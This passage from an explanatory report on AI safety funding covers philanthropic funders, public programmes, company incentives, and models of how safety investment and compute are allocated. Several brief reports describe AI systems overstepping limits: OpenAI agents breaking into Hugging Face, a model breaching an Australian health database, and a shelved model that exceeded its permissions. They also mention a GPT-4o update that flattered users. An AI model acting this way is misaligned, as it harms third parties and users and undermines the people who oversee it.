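| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3M recommended, all causes | $20M to $40M, all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30M (estimate) | About $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M safety programme | About $20M (guess) |
| OpenAI Foundation | No safety grants known | $1B pledged over a year, all causes |

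The figures for Longview and Macroscopic, which advise wealthy donors or manage their money, are much rougher than Coefficient Giving's. Longview's 2026 figure is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The range for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the fund's own estimate, as reported by the listing site Granted AI.

Even Coefficient Giving's AI safety total for 2025 depends on what one counts. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, gives $157 million for technical AI safety alone, up from $46 million the year before. The public grants from its fund for transformative AI and a second fund for global catastrophic risks add up to about $400 million. People who disagree about whether safety gets too much or too little money can therefore cite figures for the same funder and year that differ by a factor of two and a half.

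Funders also commit money before grantees spend it. Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. A 2026 total that counts such grants in full will overstate what those groups spend that year.

Forecasts deserve even more caution, because a plan made in spring can be a poor guide to the year's total. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. This forecast was too low. In August alone, it committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025.

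The OpenAI Foundation has the widest gap between promises and past giving. This non-profit controls OpenAI and holds a stake in it that was worth about $130 billion at the time of the 2025 restructuring. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation promised to give $1 billion over the following year and had earlier promised $25 billion with no set date. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million.

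Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is for AI safety. The money also covers medical research, jobs and children's mental health. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the part called "AI resilience" includes making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, including natural ones. One outside guess is that the safety share for 2026 is $250 million. The foundation's best-documented grants of 2025 went to 208 community non-profits, which shared $40.5 million.

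### Staff who look for grantees

Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grantees through their own research instead of waiting for applications. An investigator on staff studies a group, talks to the people who run it and recommends an amount. Coefficient Giving has recently shortened this process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, it approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will draw mathematicians into AI safety.

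A proposal that divides opinion has an advantage here because it needs only one convinced grantmaker and one colleague who agrees, rather than a high average score from five reviewers. But grantmakers may not consider a researcher they have never heard of, however good her idea.

Staff time is also scarce, and Coefficient Giving calls it the main limit on its growth. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Berger notes in his letter that helping to create a new grantee initially takes far more work per dollar than giving more to an existing one. A funder in a hurry therefore has a reason to favour teams it already knows, even if they don't have the best ideas.

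Coefficient Giving is trying to counter this with Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it, with more available for exceptional teams, according to the terms quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

As the field has grown, the funder has moved from a decade of looser grantmaking to funding objective-driven research. Berger recalls that the early safety grants felt highly speculative and left grantees a lot of freedom to explore. One of them, in 2019, was $250,000 for a summer programme that some students ran on the side. By early 2025, his technical team had concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than useful research approaches. The team published a detailed call for proposals on several priority research directions, which helped produce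 more than 200 grants in 2025.

### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluates applications through what it calls the S-process, for "simulation process". Outside evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications and estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, rather than giving each application a single score. Economists call this kind of estimate a marginal utility function.

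Suppose, with invented figures, that a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for group X would do 9 units of good, the second 4 and the third 1. For group Y, her figures are 6, 5 and 3. With $100,000 to give, she would fund X. With $300,000, she would give $100,000 to X and $200,000 to Y, because the three best uses are worth 9, 6 and 5. Software can use estimates like these to work out how she would divide any budget.

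Tallinn, the only funder in the 2025 round, entered his own curves showing how much he valued leaving money to each recommender's judgement. The software simulated many ways of dividing his money among the recommenders. They discussed the applications and revised their own curves during the round, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, six on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. An artificial thirteenth recommender, which averaged everybody's curves, accounted for $3.58 million, or about 10 percent of the total. The other 90 percent followed the preferences of particular recommenders, so an applicant could receive a lot of money from a few enthusiasts even if everyone else was indifferent. The $336,000 recommended for The Future Society, an AI policy group, came entirely from the Freedom Track.

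The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, is a weaker example than it first appears. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for it and the Main Track $46,000, but $1,392,000 of this was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give, and the algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such pledges. Across the whole round, $9.71 million, or 28 percent, depended on matching. Only $6.15 million of the recommended money had reached recipients when the fund published its list.

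Nobody has published a test of whether the S-process picks better projects than a panel would. Wang's study of rejected AI papers gives some reason to doubt it, since a lone supporter's enthusiasm did not predict citations. Recommenders are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours and still had to rely heavily on heuristics. Recommenders in that position will probably rely on what they already know about an applicant.

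Almost all of the 2025 awards were for "general support", which recipients may spend as they think best. This counts against the simple version of the claim that funders prefer stated objectives. Tallinn's fund and, in its early years, Coefficient Giving cared about a group's purpose and put much less emphasis on targets. But requiring a particular purpose can also exclude people. Someone who wants to build an artificial world and see what evolves in it could apply to either funder without specifying a result, but would still have to persuade the funder that the project helps humanity survive AI.

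The three tracks also provide some evidence about funding for safety and ethics. The fund had expected the Fairness and Freedom Tracks to recommend between $2 million and $4 million each. The Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million, including $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University, and the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million. Recommenders on every track could support applicants from outside it, so these totals don't show exactly how much each kind of work received.

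### Public programmes for safety

The British government has been among the more active public funders of AI safety. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a fairly conventional competition that drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The organisers judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

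Fewer than 8 percent of applicants won grants, about the same success rate as for the European Research Council's Advanced Grants, and feasibility was a criterion in the first round of selection. Some unusual projects still won. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a way of training neural networks whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, to make it more predictable. They will also test whether a change to a standard part of language models speeds up training and improves performance. Their grant funds safety research, but a critic could reasonably call part of the work capabilities research or basic science.

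The £27 million for the Alignment Project's first round includes private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia have joined the coalition of funders. Adding the project's total to a list of company donations and philanthropic grants will therefore count some of the money twice.

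The future of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is uncertain. When the institute announced the 60 winners, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. It later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants. The institute's other schemes are small. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, it announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for protecting infrastructure and social systems. Its separate Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

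The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs high-risk research, runs the larger British programme, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as power grids and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

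ARIA had reserved £18 million of this for a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he would probably have chosen none of the teams. He expected many of the capabilities they would work on to arrive soon anyway, as AI models in general improved.

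Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, has turned ARIA's programme towards cybersecurity and the resilience of society. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she writes that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The money went to mathematical tools that AI agents can use to prove that software behaves as specified. ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and funds them to work in eight-week sprints.

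The change of plan shows how far a public funder can depart from a stated aim when it gives its directors discretion. It also makes the £59 million harder to classify. The programme began as an attempt to contain powerful AI, but much of its work is now on proving that ordinary software is secure, which many computer scientists would fund even if they had no concern about misaligned AI.

In the United States, the main example of an earmarked scheme is the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which is older and smaller. The NSF announced $10.9 million for it in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reported that the money went to 11 projects, so the average was just under $1 million. The programme took its last proposals in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled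 Systems* (2023).

Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $5 million to the NSF for this programme, so adding the foundation's grants to the NSF's awards would count that money twice. If all of it went to the 11 projects, taxpayers provided $5.9 million, and the awards reflected to a large extent the foundation's judgement about safety rather than the government's.

In 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the defence research agency DARPA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked universities about their ability to do research for a planned scheme called AI Forge. According to Granted AI, the scheme is meant to offer awards of $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year, on subjects such as interpretability and control. The request for information, with responses due in June, did not itself offer any funding.

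### Public programmes for machines that keep learning

DARPA has also funded more exploratory research. In 2017 it launched Lifelong Learning Machines, a program to develop systems that keep learning from experience while in use. Most AI systems at the time learned from a fixed set of examples and then stopped. DARPA said in its launch statement that such systems could not handle anything their programming or training had not covered, while even simple animals adapt.

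DARPA wanted adaptive machines for military use, where situations are unpredictable. DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines* also says that current systems are "inherently subject to safety hazards" when they encounter something outside their training. DARPA therefore used safety to argue for one of the clearest public investments in adaptive machines, and an official who wanted controllable systems could have approved it for that reason alone.

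The programme also became more practical. DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines Workshop* (2021) describes a second phase that concentrated on practical systems and on moving results into "deployed self‐learning systems". Teledyne, one of the contractors, reported on its part of the work in 2022. The programme is therefore better evidence of what DARPA wanted in the late 2010s than of what it would pay for now.

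Lifelong learning is related to open-endedness but distinct from it. A drone that adjusts to a damaged wing has learned something new for itself, but it needn't keep surprising and teaching an observer, as Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires. DARPA has also supported work on open-world novelty, in which an AI system has to notice and handle changes in how its surroundings work. Here too, the novelty comes from the surroundings rather than the system.

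European artificial-life projects, which study lifelike behaviour in simulated creatures, robots or chemistry, are closer to what Stanley and Lehman have in mind. The total public funding for these projects is unclear, as is the total for DARPA's two programmes, so there is no sound basis for estimating the ratio of government funding for safety to that for open-ended research.

Even with those totals, the programs would be hard to compare. Lifelong Learning Machines began seven years before Safeguarded AI, when far less money of any kind went to AI. Safeguarded AI's £59 million is a budget for several years, the Alignment Project's £27 million is a round of awards funded by many sources, and the NSF's $10.9 million is a round funded partly by philanthropy. A fair comparison would at least have to convert these figures into public money spent per year.

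Programme labels make it hard to compare funding for AI safety and open-ended AI. Safety has named programmes because governments decided it was a distinct problem. A computer scientist who studies evolving robots may get her money from an ordinary robotics panel, so her grant won't appear in a list of special programmes for open-ended AI. A list of safety programmes will likewise omit a safety researcher's ordinary computer science grant. Comparing earmarked programmes shows which subjects governments have wanted to be seen supporting, but it can miss much of the research they have funded.

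Within those limits, the lists show fairly clearly that none of these programmes funds open-endedness for its own sake. Recent British programmes name AI safety as their purpose, and DARPA's earlier programme justified adaptive machines by their usefulness. This fits the complaint Stanley and his colleagues made in 2017, but a handful of programmes in two countries is weak evidence for a general claim about governments.

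### A field with few donors

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 funding listed in the table. The percentage is rough because the figures cover slightly different things and leave out small funders, but Coefficient Giving would still be much larger than the other donors after any plausible correction. A safety researcher whose proposal it turns down can apply elsewhere, though hardly any other funder could have replaced a $20 million grant that year.

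Critics worry about how this affects the range of ideas. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that AI safety advocacy in Washington consists of a handful of organisations that share much the same tactical thinking and have every incentive to protect their positions. He expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, then to find few places to donate. If they all give to the same groups, he thinks, the sums could provoke a backlash against the whole cause. His argument applies only partly to research, since people don't campaign against an interpretability laboratory for having a large budget, as they do against visibly well-funded political groups.

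A second worry is where the donors' wealth comes from. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, for example, relies largely on grants from Coefficient Giving, and OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

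Anthropic has since gone public, as Austin Chen notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). Chen, who runs a platform for small grants, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like company employees and the OpenAI Foundation, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. One person he consulted suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety work would need money less urgently if AI stalled. Safety laboratories, however, would still have salaries to pay.

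The donors have answered parts of this criticism. Tuna and Moskovitz own no stake in OpenAI, although their foundation gave $30 million to its non-profit in 2017. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said this was partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They can't profit personally from the shares, but the amount they can give away still depends on Anthropic's share price.

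Tuna defends the spending by comparing AI with nuclear power. She thinks better early regulation could have prevented the accidents that led the United States to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence. She argues that companies under competitive pressure won't manage AI's risks alone, and that philanthropy can help with coordination. The largest share of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health, not AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures' commitments to one set of health charities at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028.

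Berger responds most directly to the charge of setting the agenda. In his letter, he warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its money over work that seems useful in many possible futures. He thinks funding whatever does enough good per dollar helps keep a funder open to what grantees know and to strategies it didn't think of. But he also wants his staff to shift some attention from comparing grants this way to pursuing more ambitious goals, and to seek a balance between the two. He reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, which was more than double the year before.

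This answer seems sincere, but a powerful donor that shows restraint is still powerful. The same letter praises staff who take responsibility for a whole problem, and Coefficient Giving now publishes priority research directions and helps to create organisations that it thinks ought to exist. Those may all be good decisions, but they also amount to setting an agenda. Tallinn's fund, with a tenth of the money, has given up more control by letting outside recommenders shape its grants and by offering matching pledges that reward groups for finding other donors.

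China gives some idea of what happens without such donors. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that a lack of money, more than a lack of concern, is the main obstacle to independent safety work there. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, but the country has no equivalent of Coefficient Giving. Its charity law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so private donors rarely fund organisations with their own agendas. Safety research continues in universities, under government direction and in companies that sell it as a service, but graduates who care about AI risk mostly take other jobs and pursue safety work as a hobby.

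## Why companies pay for controllability

Customers pay AI companies for controllable systems, which gives the companies a reason to build them that foundations and governments lack. A business that lets a language model answer its letters loses money if the model promises refunds the business doesn't offer, so it will pay more for a model that reliably follows its instructions. Companies therefore develop much of what researchers call alignment as a product feature, and would do so even if none of their staff feared losing control of an AI system.

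Customers can also leave. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue from two customers and warned investors that many large clients had no long-term contracts. A supplier in that position would soon lose revenue if its model began to ignore instructions.

### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research and became a standard step in making a chatbot. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems for goals that nobody could write as a scoring formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which clip came closer to the goal. About 900 of these judgments were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

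For a language model, the method has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts people's choices. The usual formula is: probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives A 73 percent.
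3. The company trains the language model to write answers with high scores, but subtracts a penalty if the model drifts far from how it wrote before. Without the penalty, it tends to find strange answers that score well and that no person would like.

The method's commercial value became clear in 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Smaller models cost less to run, so a technique from safety research had produced a cheaper product that customers liked better. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

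Companies still train models on human preferences, but this is now one of several stages. In 2022, Anthropic replaced people's judgments about harmful answers with those of an AI model following a written list of principles. Companies also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, treats human labels, AI feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour as alternative ways of gathering data for safety training.

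This history makes it hard to say how much a company spends on safety. The same training can make a model more helpful, less likely to assist a criminal and easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably record its cost under either safety or product development. But the history does support the claim that companies prefer controllable products, and it shows that this preference has led them to fund some research that safety researchers wanted anyway.

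### Two decisions in 2026

In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Businesses increasingly let AI agents work on their computers, where a model that exceeds its permissions can delete files or break into other systems.

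Shelving a model is expensive. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. OpenAI presumably faces the same pressure, so it must have expected a release to cost more than the delay.

Fear of losing customers may not have been the only reason for the decision. Business Today notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had come under scrutiny after experimental systems appeared to violate their limits. In one reported case, an OpenAI model breached a database of Australia's health system. Fear of regulators or of the model itself could also explain the decision.

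In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the company's IPO prospectus, which means the move involved nearly 3 percent of the staff. Revenue in the year to September was over $6.6 million per employee, so 150 average employees would account for about $1 billion. That overstates the cost of the move, since the engineers still work for the company and customers would not have left immediately.

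Business customers ask for all three of these, and only some of the work would count as AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked several of Anthropic's models that year and mentions problems with how one of them, Fable, retained data. The company's revenue still grew 45 percent in the third quarter, which he calls slow by its standards. Anthropic could have moved the engineers for purely commercial reasons.

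### When a market supplies too little safety

Tsoy studies a market in which one company, the provider, supplies a language model to several competing firms. In his example, the firms are travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can each pay for additional safety training, and they make their decisions in a fixed order:

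1. The provider chooses how much safety data, n, to collect and train on.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own, k, to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

The provider's data helps every firm, but it suits each one's business less well than the firm's own data would. Tsoy therefore counts it as n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A firm's cost per unit sold is:

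cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the model's remaining mistakes are to the firm, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. The firm adds data until one more example would cost as much as it saves, which happens at a total of:

k + n^ρ = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

In this formula, λ is the price of an example and A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. If the provider has already supplied this much or more, the firm adds nothing.

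Competition generally makes the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. A travel agency with a better chatbot has lower costs, so it can also take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. If five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, then under his formulas each firm aims for about 50 percent more safety data than the industry would choose jointly.

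The provider has the opposite problem. It collects too little safety data because it pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the provider charges a flat subscription and bargains on equal terms, so that it keeps half of each firm's gain. As long as the firms are adding data of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The firms would pay it to collect more, but the bargaining gives them no way to do so.

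Each firm makes up for this shortfall by adding data until it reaches the same total, so the finished chatbots are no less safe, but five firms waste money by paying separately for work the provider could have done once. The finished product can fall short of the industry's best level only when the provider does all the safety training. With the same subscription and similarity as before, it falls short if there are two or three firms. With four, the two effects cancel, and with five the provider invests slightly too much.

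Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety never lowers total investment in this model, although a strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues had found that a weak rule could backfire in an earlier model with a single firm as the customer. Fines for accidents and well-targeted subsidies raise investment, but fines reduce profits and subsidies cost public money.

Tsoy's model is theoretical, and he doesn't test it against any company's spending. The main version assumes a single provider, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and are directly harmed when their own chatbots misbehave. The model also covers only mistakes that become steadily rarer with more data, such as rude replies or bad advice. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so his results can't show whether companies do enough about the dangers that worry most safety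 donors.

### Harms that fall on other people

In Tsoy's formula, b includes only costs that reach the firm. A chatbot that insults a customer can add to b because the customer complains. But if the chatbot helps someone attack another company's computers, the person who paid for it may be satisfied, and the harm may not count toward b. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a different company.

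Extending the formula gives an estimate of how much this weakens the incentive. If outsiders bear three quarters of the harm from accidents and β is again 1, the firm counts only a quarter of the harm and aims for half as much safety data as it would if it bore all of it. With half the data, accidents happen twice as often. Lawsuits and fines can restore some of the incentive by making the firm pay for harm to outsiders.

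Liability can't give companies enough financial reason to prevent the largest harms. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites a warning in the prospectus that damages from a catastrophe could be too large for Anthropic to insure against. A company can't pay out more than it owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs the company no more, so it has no further financial reason to prevent the worse one.

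Users don't always notice when a chatbot harms them, and may even enjoy what causes the harm. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's admission that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood." A reward model trained on people's choices learns to favour whatever they choose, including flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become excessively agreeable, partly because the company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Users noticed that fault within days, but they might never trace a gradual loss of skill or judgment to a chatbot.

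Waiting until harm is visible can be expensive for the company too. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at considerable cost. This risk gives Anthropic a commercial reason to test models for hidden problems, but only those it expects someone to find.

A company's owners can also choose to pay for safety that customers don't demand. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board, so outside investors would struggle to force the company to cut its safety work. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and he concludes that the company won't slow its development of more powerful models unless the rest of the industry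 does the same.

### How much staff and computing power safety gets

How a laboratory divides its computing power is often a better measure of its priorities than its public statements, because every research team wants more computing power. In the best-known pledge of this kind, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The work belonged to a new group, the Superalignment team.

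The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so it was smaller than it sounds. If the company's computing power grew fourfold, the promised amount would be only 5 percent of the total. OpenAI also seems to have fallen well short of the pledge. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

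There is less public data on the number of safety staff. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was one former employee's count and excluded people who worked on the safety of existing products, but it suggests that disbanding the team reduced the work as well as reorganising it.

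Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company has published the most recent figure, which Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*: safety received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. Safety's share was 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out.

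Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Training on human preferences could easily fall into that group. Anthropic also says that some safety research depends more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But Gan notes that the 6 percent comes from best-effort labels for a single week, which may not have been typical.

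Safety's share also depends on what it is measured against. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The other 73 percent or more covered research, model development, internal use and free users. If research had taken exactly 73 percent, safety's 6 percent of that would have been about 4.4 percent of all spending on computing power. For comparison, Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

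The Indian Express reports that Anthropic did not disclose in its prospectus how much it spends on safety research, and that it described the returns on that spending as unclear. Anthropic also told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. In its post on measurement, the company said it expected its figures to change if the industry agreed to slow down together. That is consistent with the idea that competition holds down safety research's share of resources, although Anthropic didn't say whether that share would rise or fall.

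### Who should give up computing power for safety

To do more safety research, a laboratory has to take computing power from something else. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable. In his model, capability research, safety research and customers receive shares x, s and i of the total computing power, so x + s + i = 1. A regulator chooses the shares and the laboratory has no profit motive of its own, so unlike Tsoy's model, this one can't show whether companies invest too little in safety.

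The model covers a period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Throughout this period there is some risk that people permanently lose control of AI:

risk per month = (risk from using current models + risk from each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the accumulated knowledge about safety. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the risk, so knowledge gained early protects people for longer. The regulator tries to minimise the total risk, but customers can lose only a certain amount of service, and no stage of progress can come more than 12 months late.

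Customers lose service immediately when computing power is taken from them, but nothing is delayed. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs the use of dangerous models. In Gan's main scenario, halving capability research's share of computing power would extend the period from 18 months to about 22. Customers would then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research would free up when the period ends.

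The cheaper way to get extra safety therefore depends on how much of that freed computing power customers could use. In the main scenario, customers should pay for the extra safety if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power after the period ends. Below that share, Gan finds it cheaper to slow capability research.

The main scenario starts with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising safety's share to 14.8 percent by taking computing power from customers lowers that chance to about 58 percent. Spending the same customer budget mostly at the start lowers it to 51 percent. The initial 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says it isn't an estimate. If he starts from 25 percent instead, early spending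 lowers the chance to 14 percent.

Gan's advice depends on how a laboratory already divides its computing power. If capability research takes more than about 63.5 percent, it becomes the better place to take computing power from, however much customers could use. Anthropic's 73 percent suggests that it should slow its capability research, though this figure also includes free users and internal use. The estimates he cites for OpenAI fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, so the advice for one company could change within a year. The advice also depends on how one values service to customers, and other plausible valuations move the threshold to as little as 36.5 percent or to far above 100.

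Customers' wishes shape Anthropic's products, but the company spends most of its computing power on work other than serving current customers, much of it on models it hopes to sell later. Anthropic told investors that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply, and described itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it keeps some computing power for research when it could have sold that power to customers.

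Safety work that improves capability also causes problems in Gan's model. He tests 13 assumptions about how safety research works and looks for a fixed division of computing power that does well under all of them. When safety work doesn't improve capability, a fixed division keeps the risk of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of the best rule he compares. When it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points, even when customers can use all the freed computing power. A regulator who can't tell the two kinds of work apart would therefore struggle to set a sensible safety quota.

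### What yearly bonuses do to exploratory research

A large research budget doesn't guarantee that researchers can explore. Kenneth Stanley, whose maze experiments began the case against objectives, has worked at Uber and OpenAI and now leads open-endedness research at the start-up Lila Sciences. In a conversation that Lux Capital published as *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, he describes how companies wear down research groups they set up to explore freely.

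When a company's leaders create a group for basic research, they usually tell its members, sincerely, not to worry about products. But at the end of the year, managers evaluate everyone and give bonuses and promotions to people whose work seems good for the company. Researchers respond to these rewards, so they stop proposing unusual projects that won't have results by the next evaluation, even though nobody has forbidden them.

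A researcher who kept choosing projects that were unlikely to succeed, like the earlier example with a 5 percent chance, could go years without a bonus while colleagues on safer projects received theirs. Stanley adds that employees can leave when a risky project goes badly, whereas doctoral students tend to stay because they want to finish their degrees.

Resentment from colleagues also threatens the group. Staff who answer for sales or deadlines wonder why the company pays people who have no targets. Stanley thinks only the chief executive can protect such a group for long, but chief executives have little time to think about how research works, and sooner or later they ask when the work will pay off.

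He says that companies' treatment of research depends on their finances and age. In good times, or early in a company's life, leaders can afford to support basic research. When money is tight or the company matures, investors ask how the research will make money, and managers pass the question down. He gives Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, as an example of a great research group that thrived and then ended. A survey of company research in a year of generous funding could therefore find much more support for basic research than one taken three years later.

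Stanley thinks this is a mistake even from the company's point of view. A successful business keeps an exploratory laboratory partly to find the idea that could make its main product obsolete before a rival does. If the laboratory has to meet the same targets as everyone else, it will tend to improve the existing product and lose its value as insurance. He still wants limits on what researchers do. For example, an AI laboratory can refuse to pay for finger painting without telling its researchers what to discover.

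Stanley sees the same danger in the leading AI companies. They used to divide their resources among teams with different approaches, but after large language models succeeded, they put most of those resources into one. He accepts that this was a rational response to a real breakthrough. But he worries that companies will keep improving on their chosen measures until they get stuck, as the robots did in his mazes, and will then need to backtrack. He also says the wrong approach can look excellent until late on, which makes his warning hard to test, because continued progress wouldn't prove him wrong.

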